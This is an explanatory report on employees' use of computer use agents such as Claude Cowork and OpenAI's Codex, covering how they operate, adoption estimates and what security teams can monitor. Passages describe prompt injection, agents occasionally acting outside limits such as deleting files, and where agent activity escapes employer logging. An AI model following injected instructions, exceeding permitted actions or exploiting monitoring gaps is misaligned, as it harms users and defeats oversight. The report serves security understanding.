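# Employees' use of computer use agents, and what IT and security teams can see of it

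## What is a computer use agent, and how does one come to run on a work computer?

A computer use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a person by operating a computer's screen, browser, applications or files. The person writes a request in ordinary language, such as "collect last month's receipts in a spreadsheet", and the agent opens the files, types in the figures and saves the result. During 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, added such agents to the desktop apps they offer to companies and individuals, while Microsoft had early versions in its Copilot assistant. Some employees use the agents under their employer's contract, while others install the same software and sign in with their own accounts. In both cases, the agent often works on the employee's files and in programs where the employee has already signed in, so its actions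 can look a lot like the employee's.

### How the agent operates a computer

A computer use agent can carry out tasks on a computer, such as renaming forty files. An ordinary chatbot returns text, so it can explain how to rename the files, but a person still has to do it. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for software developers, describes in detail the cycle an agent follows to carry out a task.

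A computer use agent combines an AI model with a program that takes screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard for it. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions. Anthropic's list has 17 entries, including taking a screenshot, zooming in on part of the screen, several kinds of click, scrolling, typing and waiting. When the model selects the screenshot action, the program captures the screen and sends back the image. The model uses the image to locate the relevant button or field and replies with an action, such as a left click 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top. The program clicks there and returns a new screenshot, which the model uses to choose its next step. This cycle repeats without further input from the user until the model replies with only text or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

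The model can also ask for several actions in one reply, such as a click, typing and a screenshot. The program runs them in order and stops at the first one that fails. Anthropic advises developers who want a human to confirm important actions to put the check before each action, because a batch can complete a whole operation in one turn. It also warns that Claude sometimes carries on as if a step had worked, without checking the result. A click that misses the right button can then spoil every step after it.

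Some agents don't rely only on pictures of the screen. Anthropic has a separate browser tool that reads and acts on the web page itself. According to MacStories' *OpenAI's New Codex App Has the Best 'Computer Use' Feature*, OpenAI built its computer use feature on a macOS accessibility feature, whereas most competing products record the screen and simulate clicks.

Companies automated office work with macros and scripts long before computer use agents existed. A script's author fixes every step in advance, and the script tends to break when somebody moves a button. An agent chooses each step from what is on the screen at that moment, so it can cope with the moved button, but nobody can list its actions beforehand, and two runs of the same request may differ. A security team can compare what a script did with what its author wrote, but the closest thing to a written plan for an agent may be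 the employee's request, which is often a sentence or two.

The loop also exposes the agent to a kind of attack that a fixed script does not face. The model reads the user's request and the screen together, and it can mistake text on the screen for part of the request. Prompt injection is text placed in a page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows such instructions even when they conflict with the user's request. The company trains the model to resist them and runs classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) on the screenshots. When a classifier flags a likely injection, it steers the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Anthropic still tells developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data.

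### Claude Cowork as an example

Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work outside programming. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) presents the first version, in which the user gave Claude access to a chosen folder and Claude could read, edit and create files there. For example, it could sort and rename everything in a downloads folder, or turn screenshots into a list of expenses. Claude makes a plan and works through it, and the user can queue more tasks in the meantime.

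Anthropic later added control of the screen, which Cowork treats as a last resort. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude first looks for a connector, a link to a service such as Gmail, Slack or Microsoft 365 through which it can fetch or change data without opening a window. Many connectors use an MCP server, a program that gives an agent tools or data through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. If no connector fits, Claude may use a browser, either the one inside the Claude desktop app or the user's own Chrome. It clicks and types on the desktop only when neither option works. Screen control comes last because it is slower and more error-prone. Claude can pull messages through the Slack connector in seconds, but working through the Slack window takes much longer.

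Claude Code, the company's programming agent, follows much the same order but adds typed system commands before the browser. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, screen control is reserved for things that nothing else can reach. In an office, that might mean an internal dashboard or an old accounting package. Two similar requests may therefore leave different traces, one in an online service's records and the other only on the employee's machine.

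The user has to approve a prompt before Claude works in an application. Anthropic blocks some sensitive applications by default, such as trading and cryptocurrency platforms, and users can add others to a blocklist. In the version of Claude Code that runs in a terminal window, approval lasts for one session, and the prompt includes a warning for the most powerful programs. For example, approving Finder, the Mac's file manager, lets the agent read or write any file. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, uses similar prompts, but the user can choose "Always allow" to stop them for that application.

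These prompts are fairly coarse, so an employee who lets the agent into an email program gives it access to the whole mailbox. The agent's actions after that depend largely on the model's training and on any further prompts the software shows the user. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid risky operations such as transferring funds or deleting files, but says Claude may occasionally act outside these limits.

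A sandbox limits what a program can reach. Anthropic says computer use has "no sandbox between Claude and your applications", although it advises developers to use a sandboxed environment with its own virtual display. On an employee's laptop, the agent works on the real desktop, and its screenshots can capture anything visible there, including other people's personal information. Anthropic strongly advises against using the feature to manage financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or applications that hold other people's personal data, a list that covers much ordinary office work.

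Claude's actions in one application can also affect another, despite per-application permissions. If Claude clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening.

### Intended use and departures from it

Intended use means what the employee asked for, within what the employer allows. A departure is any agent action outside intended use, whatever its cause.

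Suppose a firm lets its accounts staff use an agent on the invoices folder, and a clerk asks it to put the totals of the March invoices in a spreadsheet. Reading the invoices and filling in the spreadsheet are intended use. If the agent also deletes eleven invoices, that is a departure from intended use. The agent may have taken them for duplicates, or one invoice may have contained text telling it to delete the others, which would be prompt injection. The clerk may also have had something to hide and asked for the deletion, against the firm's rules. The folder looks the same in all three cases. Attribution means working out which person, agent or program caused a recorded action, and even a correct attribution may not reveal the motive. A link that opens in an unapproved browser is also a departure, but a small one for which it would be odd to blame anybody.

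### Where the work runs, and on whose account

An endpoint is a security team's term for a laptop, desktop or other device on which an employee works. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on these devices to record and check what programs do. The logs typically go to a security information and event management system (SIEM), where the security team collects and searches them. This monitoring depends on the activity taking place on a device the company manages, which is only sometimes the case with agents.

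When Claude or Codex clicks through applications, it does so on the employee's own desktop, where the company's EDR also runs. But Anthropic runs the code of a local Cowork session in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated inside the real one. The EDR sensor on the laptop does not automatically cover activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets companies install their sensor there too, but this feature is still in beta.

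An agent can also run on remote servers instead of the employee's computer. Cowork can run on Anthropic's servers, where a task continues after the employee shuts the laptop. OpenAI's Codex Cloud gives each task an isolated workspace that keeps running while the computer sleeps, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. xAI's *Teams and enterprises* describes a similar arrangement, in which each user gets a hosted virtual machine for the work and only the chat, review and approvals take place on the employee's device. Where the agent runs therefore determines whether the employer's own security software could record what it does.

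An employee can steer a Cowork session from a phone while the browsing happens on the office laptop. Anthropic notes that the traffic appears to the websites to come from that laptop.

The type of account determines whether the employer can get administrative controls and activity records from the AI provider. A managed account falls under the employer's business contract with the provider, which comes with these controls and with access to records such as session transcripts (the prompts, replies and tool calls of one task). The employer may retrieve records through a Compliance API, an interface the provider runs for this purpose, or receive a stream of events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending activity records to a monitoring system. A personal account is between the provider and the employee, so the employer ordinarily cannot get either controls or records from the provider.

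The records an employer can see depend on which account the agent uses and where it runs. An agent that uses a managed account on a company laptop may leave records with both the provider and the employer. If the employee uses a personal account on the same laptop, the employer has only its own device records. The hardest case is an agent that uses a personal account and runs in the provider's cloud. The employer may then see little more than a connection to the provider's website, and not even that if the employee starts the task from a private phone.

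An unsanctioned agent is one that someone uses for work without the employer's approval; the term in surveys is often "shadow AI". Personal accounts and unsanctioned agents overlap a great deal, but some employers permit personal accounts. OpenAI has rules for employees who have both a personal and a company account. Since October 2026, if a company has verified its web domain with OpenAI, employees who must migrate a personal workspace have seven days to do so, during which they can export their old conversations. They cannot enter the company's workspace until they have migrated or deactivated the personal one.

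### How the products reached the office in 2026

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a research preview for Mac users on its Max plan, an individual subscription. It added the cheaper Pro plan four days later, and Team and Enterprise, its plans for organisations, on 23 January. A Windows version followed in February. Anthropic introduced screen control separately on 23 March, for Pro and Max subscribers only, according to its *Release notes*. Cowork left preview on 9 April, and Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* reported that the vast majority of use came from outside engineering teams.

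OpenAI also offers a computer use agent, which it built into its programming tool, Codex. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), published on 16 April, announced that Codex could operate Mac applications in the background with its own cursor, and that several agents could do so at once while the user worked on something else. In May, users became able to start a task from a phone and have Codex use the Mac with the screen off and locked, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026). Activity on a locked Mac therefore no longer implied that a person had been sitting at it. The Windows version followed on 29 May. It takes over the active desktop and moves the visible pointer, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex's Computer Use* (2026), so a colleague walking past could see it working.

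In July, both companies made their agents available to more people. Anthropic began offering Cowork on the web and on phones on 7 July, with sessions that run in its cloud. Two days later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer office tasks, and merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes computer use on the desktop as clicking, typing and moving files in the background, either once or on a schedule. The desktop app offered Work and Codex on every plan, including the free one, so an employee who could install software on a work laptop no longer needed a subscription or a purchase order to use them.

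Microsoft was more tentative, at least early in the year. In January, Wilson, Goss and other analysts at the research firm Gartner judged that Copilot's computer use features were experimental, preview or "frontier" offerings and not ready for broad use. Their note, *Cautiously Experiment With Microsoft Copilot Computer Use Agents* (2026), advised companies to test them carefully. By June, eWeek's *OpenAI Codex Superapp Raises Enterprise Security Questions* (2026) described Microsoft as pushing towards always-on automation in Microsoft 365, with agents moving closer to email and calendars.

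The computer use agents currently available to business customers vary by provider. OpenAI offers computer use in Work and Codex to members of Enterprise workspaces whose administrators have given them access to those products and to a suitable model. It began rolling out the latest such model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to Enterprise customers on 26 October.

Anthropic's position is less clear, because its help pages of November 2026 contradict each other. The guide to the feature still limits computer use to the Pro, Max and Ultra plans and rules out Team and Enterprise. A later page about Cowork for organisations describes a gradual rollout to both business plans. On those plans, computer use works in the new version of Claude that combines chat with Cowork, once an owner of the organisation's account turns it on. It does not work in tasks that an employee starts with the older "Cowork" option. The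 later page is probably more accurate. Even so, an employer cannot tell from its plan alone whether its staff have the feature, and has to check its settings.

The order of release may have led some employees to take out individual subscriptions. For months after 23 March, a company that paid for Claude for its whole staff still could not give them computer use. An employee who wanted Claude to work through the desktop had to subscribe individually, and the records that came with the company's contract did not cover tasks run that way.

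## How many employees use these agents for routine work?

Probably a few percent of US employees had an agent do routine office work on their computer in mid-2026, but nobody has published a reliable count. The share who used any kind of agent at work was higher, and the available figures suggest it was somewhere between 3% and 9%. No representative survey appears to have asked employees whether they use an agent that operates their computer. Gallup and the US Census Bureau measure how many people and firms use AI of any kind, AI companies publish figures on their own agents, and security firms report what their software detects at their customers.

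### AI of any kind

The polling company Gallup regularly asks US employees how often they use AI in their jobs. In August 2026, 53% said they used it at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% every day (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*). This is the best baseline available because Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling and weights the answers to match the adult population. The shares have risen slowly, from 50%, 28% and 13% in February, when Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees (Kemp, 2026, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*), to 52%, 30% and 15% in the second quarter (Semafor, 2026, *More US employees are using AI, poll finds*), and then to the August figures.

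The 53% includes employees who have only asked a chatbot to reword a few emails this year. The 32% who use AI at least a few times a week is a more useful upper limit on the share who use these agents for routine work.

The Census Bureau surveys businesses, and 17% to 20% of them used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By December 2026 the figure was 25%, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis of the same survey cited in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Earlier results are hard to compare with these because the Bureau used to ask only about AI in "producing goods or services" and widened the question to any business function in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

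A quarter of firms and half of employees can both be using AI, because large firms use it more. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed responses to extra AI questions that the Bureau added to its survey over the winter of 2025–26. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. The paper reports that 18% of firms used AI, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment.

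The extra questions also covered workers' own tasks, and the answers are hard to reconcile with Gallup's. Workers used AI at 23% of firms, which accounted for 41% of employment. Yet in Gallup's poll for the last quarter of 2025, 46% of employees said they used AI. The share of employees who use AI can't be larger than the share who work somewhere that anybody uses it. Part of the gap arises because the Bureau mostly asks businesses about the previous two weeks, while Gallup counts people who use AI only a few times a year and doesn't restrict its poll to private businesses. But some of the managers who filled in the Bureau's form may not have known that their staff used AI. Bonney and colleagues did find firms where workers used AI although the firm had not formally adopted it.

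### Surveys that mention agents

The big surveys provide little information about agent use. Gallup's 2025 list of AI tools, for example, had no entry for agents. Among employees who used AI, 61% used chatbots or virtual assistants, 36% writing and editing tools, 14% coding assistants and 5% automation tools, according to a Gallup table that the blog mr-branding (2025) reproduces. An employee who had Codex tidy a folder could have ticked "coding assistants", "automation" or "chatbots", or perhaps "other", which 4% chose.

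Two surveys of small businesses come closer to measuring this. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs polled 2,473 alumni of its training programme for small-business owners, and 86% said they used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Of the owners who used AI, 18% used "agentic AI", or about 15% of everyone surveyed. The findings describe only the programme's alumni, who are probably keener on new tools than most owners.

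The categories in that survey also overlap. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 54% of AI-using owners relied on AI features inside their existing software, with "QuickBooks AI Agents" as one example. An owner whose accounting software includes something sold as an agent could reasonably count it as a built-in feature, agentic AI, or both.

The US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the polling firm Ipsos asked people what they do with AI, without using the word "agent". Half of workers at small businesses use AI at work, according to MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*. Of those, 64% mainly use it for personal productivity, such as drafting and summarising, and 26% for help with recurring tasks. Only 6%, or about 3% of all small-business workers, said they use it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement. This is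 a rough estimate of agent use, since it could include automation that involves no agent and miss people who closely supervise one.

Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* reports a much larger number. The 80% is the share of Fortune 500 companies with at least one active agent built in Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, Microsoft's tools for making agents with little or no programming. An agent counted as active if someone used it at least once, or it ran at least once by itself, in the last 28 days of November 2025. A company with 200,000 staff could therefore be included because one employee used one agent once, and that agent might not operate anyone's computer.

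### Codex, Cowork and Perplexity's agents

Users of Codex and Cowork belong in the count even if their agent never moves the mouse pointer. OpenAI is the only main provider to have given a number of users. On 2 June it said that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, about 20% of them knowledge workers, eWeek reported. In July it said that over a million people were using Codex for work other than coding, according to Express Computer. A fifth of 5 million is a million, so the July statement probably describes the same group rather than further growth. Neither number is a count of employees in any one country.

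OpenAI has also published a much more detailed study, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which gives proportions, more useful here than totals. OpenAI employed or paid all of the study's authors. Among people on personal plans who used ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days to mid-June 2026, fewer than 1% used Codex. On business plans, the figure was 17.3%.

Most people with business accounts never opened Codex, but those who did used it heavily. It produced 63.3% of the output tokens (the units of text a model generates) across business accounts. The number of weekly users had grown more than fivefold since 1 January, with faster growth among non-developers.

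The 17.3% figure doesn't cleanly separate people who hand work to AI from people who only chat with it. Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3% of exchanges in Codex used at least one external tool, as did 21.9% of exchanges in ChatGPT. So some people in the 17.3% may only have asked Codex questions, while some ChatGPT users outside it had the chatbot browse the web or run code for them.

Anthropic has not published a comparable figure for Cowork. *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) describes a sample of 1.2 million sessions from more than 600,000 organisations, taken between 11 and 31 May. These numbers can't be used to count users, because Anthropic collected a fixed maximum number of sessions per hour and the sample would have been about the same size if usage had doubled. The company warns that every number in the analysis is a share of sampled sessions. The number of organisations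 does show that Cowork had spread widely within five months of its launch. It is little help in estimating how many people at each organisation used Cowork, because Anthropic doesn't give the organisations' sizes and the sample includes an average of only about two sessions from each.

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, launched an agent called Computer in February 2026. According to *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026), the total number of queries since launch reached 84 times the first week's total within three months. Three of the paper's four authors work for Perplexity, as PPC Land reports in *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*. The multiple is cumulative, so it would have reached 13 after 13 weeks even if usage had stayed flat. At 84, the average week had about six and a half times as many queries as the first, which is still fast growth.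 Without the first week's number, these figures can't be converted into a number of people.

### Which tasks people hand over

Anthropic's sample has the most detail on routine office work. An automated system sorted the sessions into 20 categories. The largest was business processes and operations, with 33.4% of sessions. Typical tasks in this category were combining scattered updates into one report, building checklists for new staff and reconciling spreadsheets. Content creation, such as slide decks, proposals and first drafts, came next with 16.4%. Software development accounted for 8.7%, research for 6.4%, data analysis for 5.8% and extracting information from documents for 4.1%.

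Operations is the top category partly because Anthropic's list has no separate entries for finance, marketing or human resources, so much of that work is counted there. About 5% of sessions were for personal uses, such as hobbies. The figures don't show how often Claude controlled the screen, a feature that organisations on Team and Enterprise plans did not yet have in May.

People use Perplexity's Computer for a similar mix of tasks, with more research. In a random sample of 100,000 queries, 25.8% were for research and analysis and 18.6% were for creating documents and other material. The tasks were longer than those people usually give a chatbot. When users gave nearly identical requests to Computer and to Perplexity's ordinary search, Computer worked for 26 minutes per session on average, compared with 33 seconds for search. An employee could easily leave the desk during a 26-minute task,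 which matters if someone later needs to establish who was at the keyboard.

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied use of Perplexity's earlier browser agent, the assistant in its Comet browser, between July and October 2025. Only 30% of requests were for professional use, while 55% were personal and 16% educational. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9%, followed by summarising research and creating or editing documents, at 7% each. The share of work may well have risen since, because Comet was new and Perplexity had opened it to university students worldwide during the study. Still, a count of everyone who used a browser agent would have greatly overstated use at work.

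Codex remains mostly a tool for software work, even on business accounts. But Johnston and colleagues found that people in sales, marketing and recruiting often used it to make documents, presentations and other "knowledge artifacts". They also found that users were giving it bigger jobs over time. Using a small sample of personal accounts, they had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of Codex users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

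These tasks are similar to what people already do with AI in general. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, the uses named most often in the Census Bureau's survey were writing or editing (85%), searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they now spend less time searching and writing. An agent can also take over the steps around the writing, such as finding the files, copying the figures across and saving the result in the right place.

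### Which occupations lead

In Gallup's August figures, 44% of employees in technology used AI daily, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries. Yang and colleagues found that people in digital technology were also the largest group adopting Comet's agent, at 28% of adopters. Together with people in academia, finance, marketing and entrepreneurship, they made up more than 70%.

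Codex use is even more lopsided. At companies where Johnston and colleagues had good data on job titles, the average engineer generated 26.8% of their output tokens in Codex and the rest in ChatGPT. The average was 15.2% for data and analytics staff and 1.9% for legal staff. But Codex accounted for 17.6% of all the tokens that legal staff generated. The two legal figures can both be true only if a few lawyers used Codex very heavily and most did not use it at all. A department with low average use can therefore still have one or two people running agents all day.

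OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams used Codex for almost nothing in January 2026. By early April it produced about 20% of their output, and within another month about 75%. Few other companies will move that fast, because OpenAI was running training sessions, put no limit on usage and employs people who know the product unusually well.

*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), however, finds that adoption falls sharply in the highest-paid and most-educated occupations. It compares the tasks in each occupation with agent configurations that people have shared on GitHub, a site for publishing code. This shows whether somebody has built and shared an agent for a kind of task, so it can be used to rank occupations, but not to work out what share of workers in them use agents.

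### What security firms' figures add

Security firms can observe some use directly, so they don't have to rely on people's memory. But they also sell products to control that use, and their data come from their own customers.

Cyberhaven, which sells data protection software, announced in a press release for an agent-monitoring product that enterprise adoption of AI applications running on endpoints had grown 509% in a year, and adoption of coding assistants 357%. Growth of 509% is about a sixfold increase, but Cyberhaven did not give the starting point, so we can't tell from the figure how common these applications are. If 0.5% of employees had one a year earlier, about 3% have one now. If 5% had one, about 30% do now. "Adoption" could also mean companies, employees or installed programs. The growth supports the view that AI is moving from websites onto employees' machines, at least among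 Cyberhaven's customers.

The *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* from Akamai, an internet security company, uses data from LayerX, a browser security firm Akamai recently acquired. About 18% of users wrote an AI prompt in a given week, 30% in a month and 41% in a quarter. The weekly figure is well below the 32% of employees who told Gallup they use AI a few times a week. LayerX's customers may restrict AI more than other employers do, and people may overstate their own use. Browser monitoring may also miss prompts that employees type into a desktop app or a phone.

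Akamai's figures on accounts are more relevant to agents. About 47% of AI conversations ran under personal identities, and others used a work email address with a personal subscription, so fewer than half were under a company licence. If agent sessions follow the same pattern, employers could not get the provider's records for most of them. Whether they do is very uncertain, because the data cover conversations and the report's chapter on agents gives no usage figure.

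The closest thing to a count of these employees is data on AI browser extensions. Almost 18% of users at companies with 1,000 to 2,500 employees had at least one installed, compared with 9.5% at larger companies. About 42% of these extensions requested scripting access, the permission to run code in web pages, which an extension would need to click and type there. But many extensions use that permission only to summarise a page or correct spelling, and an installed extension may go unused for months.

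Microsoft states that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work tasks. According to a footnote, the figure comes from a survey of 1,725 data security leaders in several countries, which Microsoft commissioned from the research firm Hypothesis Group. The survey did not include ordinary employees. Microsoft does not give the wording of the question, so the 29% could be the leaders' average guess about their staff or the share of leaders who knew of such use. The survey also ran in July and August 2025, months before Cowork existed and before Codex could operate a Mac. The figure is evidence that security leaders were already worried about unsanctioned agents that summer, but it is not a reliable estimate of how many employees use them today.

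### A defensible range

All these figures are hard to interpret because "agent" can mean at least four different things. It can be a chatbot that searches the web before it answers, a feature inside accounting software, a small program that an employee has built in Copilot Studio, or a tool that opens files and clicks buttons on a laptop. Yang and colleagues, who study agents, write that the concept "resists precise definition", and employees who answer a survey will have thought about it much less. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that developers have built for agents, notes that there is little evidence on how common action-taking agents are.

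The available figures still allow rough limits. The upper limit is about 9% of US employees, which assumes that everyone who uses AI at work (53% of employees, according to Gallup) took up agents at the same rate as people on OpenAI's business plans (17.3%). This is probably too high for Codex itself, because many of the 53% barely use AI and others use personal accounts, where fewer than 1% had tried it. But it also leaves out everyone who uses only Cowork, Claude Code or another company's agent. The Ipsos survey gives a lower limit of about 3%, if small-business workers are typical and "minimal human involvement" is a fair description of using an agent. Neither limit is firm, but a claim that a third of employees were running agents in mid-2026 would need much better evidence than anyone has produced.

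The range for routine office work is lower. If only a fifth of Codex users are knowledge workers, the upper limit of 9% falls to about 2% for Codex. Cowork would add to this, perhaps substantially, because people use it mostly for office work. A few percent of US employees therefore seems plausible.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the share of sessions in which an agent clicks and types on the screen. Claude does this only when nothing else works. The number of employees whose agent has ever controlled the screen must be smaller than the number who use an agent, but nobody outside the two companies can tell by how much.

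All of these estimates describe the middle of the year. OpenAI and Anthropic widened access to their agents in July, so the share of employees who use them was very likely higher by December. No provider or pollster has published a newer figure.

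## How much of this use do security teams say they can see?

Most security and IT leaders say they have a good view of AI use at their company, but fewer than half of security chiefs are confident they could find every agent. Across surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share claiming good visibility ranges from 13% to 90%, depending on the question. None of these surveys appears to have asked about agents that operate an employee's computer, or to have checked the leaders' answers against what was running on company machines. Companies that sell visibility products sponsored nearly all of the surveys.

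### Seeing AI tools and finding every agent

Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access rights, published two surveys on this in 2026, both run by the research firm Apprize360. *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) surveyed 292 executives (chief executives, technology chiefs and vice presidents) and 492 knowledge workers in seven countries in March. Of the executives, 90% were confident in their organisation's visibility into the AI tools people used there. *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), completed in June, surveyed 306 chief information security officers (CISOs) and other senior security executives. Only 47% were confident they could identify all the AI agents in their environment, and fewer than 30% strongly agreed that they could.

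Identifying "all" agents is a much harder test than having visibility into AI tools, and a CISO who would have to explain a missed agent probably answers more cautiously than a chief executive. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't mean that companies lost sight of half their AI in three months. The 47% is more useful here because it concerns agents and comes from the people whose job is to find them.

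The country results are much weaker. In March, 31% of French workers said they had used an AI tool without explicit approval, compared with 67% of Americans. Okta suggested that this made French executives' confidence better founded. In June, French security executives came last in confidence about overseeing agents, and 88% reported at least some unsanctioned use. The March figure probably comes from about 50 French workers and the June figures from 34 executives, which is too few to rank countries.

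SailPoint, another seller of identity software, reports in *AI agents* (2025) that 52% of respondents said their company could track and audit every piece of data an AI agent accesses, 34% said it could not, and 14% did not know. Dimensional Research surveyed 353 people with security responsibilities at companies with at least 1,000 employees. The question is better than most because it is about a specific capability that somebody could test. But a company would need a record of every file that every agent opened, so I expect the true share to be well below 52%.

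SailPoint defined agents as autonomous systems that perceive, decide and act, which covers customer service bots as well as programs that operate a laptop. The survey came out in May 2025, before Cowork existed. SailPoint's conclusion that "most organizations fail to track or audit" this data contradicts its own finding that 52% do.

The lowest figure comes from Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Adoption Surges While Governance Lags* (2025), which surveyed 921 security and IT professionals with research support from Cyera, a data security firm. Only 13% reported "strong visibility" into how AI systems handle sensitive data. Respondents with a partial view would fall outside that 13% but might well have told Okta they were confident.

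### Leaders who don't know

In AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), 17.6% of the 750 leaders surveyed did not know whether employees were using unsanctioned generative AI, up from 6.3% a year earlier. The respondents were responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes, and about a third worked in each of healthcare, finance and government. AvePoint, which sells data governance software, commissioned Osterman Research to conduct the survey.

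That is a rise from roughly 49 respondents to 132, too large to be due to chance. Companies may have lost visibility, the two samples may differ, or leaders may have learnt enough to doubt the answer they would have given last year, in which case someone who says "don't know" may be better informed than someone who says "no".

On agents, 21.1% of respondents answered "don't know", but the question covered only unsanctioned tools for creating agents for work processes. An employee who installs Codex and has it tidy a folder has not obviously created an agent, so a leader could truthfully answer "no" at a company where many people do this. *The State of AI 2026* (Osterman Research, 2026), a summary of the same study, broadens the result to organisations "unable to account for unsanctioned agent activity". *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says* (Sivesind, 2026)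 changes "don't know" to "unable to detect", but a respondent may answer "don't know" because a colleague runs the detection tools.

IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* (2026) makes clear that the 82.7% who expressed high confidence were confident of preventing unauthorised access to data. AvePoint asked separately about detecting "shadow" agents, and 48.1% said they were very confident and 28.4% extremely confident. The combined 76.5% is far above the 47% in Okta's survey of CISOs, but a leader can be confident of detecting such agents in general without being confident of identifying all of them.

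AvePoint also states that 46.9% of employees rely on AI agents daily or weekly, but this is not a usable estimate of how many employees run an agent on their computer. No employees took part in the survey, so the figure is an average of the percentages that leaders gave for their own organisations. The same leaders put daily or weekly use of generative AI assistants at 49.6%, which suggests that many of them did not distinguish agents from chatbots. Both figures are well above the 32% of US employees who told Gallup that they use any AI at least a few times a week. AvePoint's examples of agent use include customer service, security assessments and restocking inventory, which a company would normally set up centrally.

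### Why unknown agents are a different quantity

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. In the previous year, 82% of respondents had discovered at least one agent they had not known about, and 41% had done so more than once. According to the press release's headline, 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments", but respondents were reporting agents they had already discovered.

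The 82% counts companies that have discovered an unapproved agent, while AvePoint's 21.1% counts respondents who didn't know whether unsanctioned use occurs. A company that scans its laptops and finds an unapproved agent belongs in the 82%, and its security chief can tell AvePoint that unsanctioned use occurs. A company that never looks has no discovery to report, and its security chief may answer "don't know" or, if she assumes the best, "no". If that company bought a scanner, it might well move into the 82% and out of the 21.1%, so better detection can make the first figure look worse and the second look better.

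Employers would like to know how many agents are running now without the security team's knowledge. Leaders cannot report this number directly, because they would have to count agents they are unaware of.

The Cloud Security Alliance also found that 68% had high confidence in their visibility into agents, and it treats the 82% as evidence against that confidence. That is partly fair, but the published figures do not separate agents discovered by accident after six months from those caught by a routine scan on their second day, which would be a reason for confidence. Respondents most often named internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and language model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%), so the discoveries were not mainly of desktop agents.

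Palo Alto Networks, a security company, advertises Gartner's *Confronting the Risks of Shadow AI With Endpoint Application Control* with the finding that 69% of organisations "suspect or have evidence" that employees use prohibited public AI tools. The figure combines organisations that have evidence of this use with those that only suspect it.

Nokod's *The Invisible Enterprise AI Jungle* (2026), a survey of 200 CISOs, reports that security teams see only 44% of the apps, agents and automations that business users build for themselves. Nokod's business is securing this kind of software. The category includes work made in tools such as Copilot Studio, Power Automate and UiPath, so it can include a fixed script that moves email attachments into a folder. It probably leaves out most of what employees do with Cowork, because they ask it to do a task and don't build anything.

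The 44% figure is also probably an average of guesses. Calculating the share of these items that a team tracks requires knowing the total, including the items it does not track. Nokod's announcement gives no method for finding that total, and about 80% of the same security teams lacked full visibility.

### What the sponsors sell

The sponsors' interests probably affect the choice of questions and headlines more than the answers. Sponsors can use nearly any answer to sell a visibility product, since they can offer it to leaders who say they cannot see AI use and call the rest overconfident. Okta, AvePoint, Neon Cyber and the Cloud Security Alliance all report high confidence alongside a less reassuring figure.

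Survey sponsors also tend to recommend remedies that match their own products. Okta recommends giving each agent a managed identity, Nokod recommends monitoring what business users build, and Neon Cyber, a browser security company, recommends controls in the browser. A survey about how worried people are cannot show which of these measures works, though all of them may be sensible.

These surveys also did not sample employers at random, and people who agree to a survey on AI security may be unusually interested in the subject. SailPoint's respondents received a small payment, which is common in market research. A larger sample does not make up for non-random recruitment, so the 13% figure is not more representative than Okta's 47% just because it comes from 921 people.

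### Comparing workers' answers with leaders' estimates

The most promising survey design asks workers what they do and asks leaders what they think workers do. Neon Cyber tried this in May 2026 with 169 US security and IT leaders and 227 US knowledge workers.

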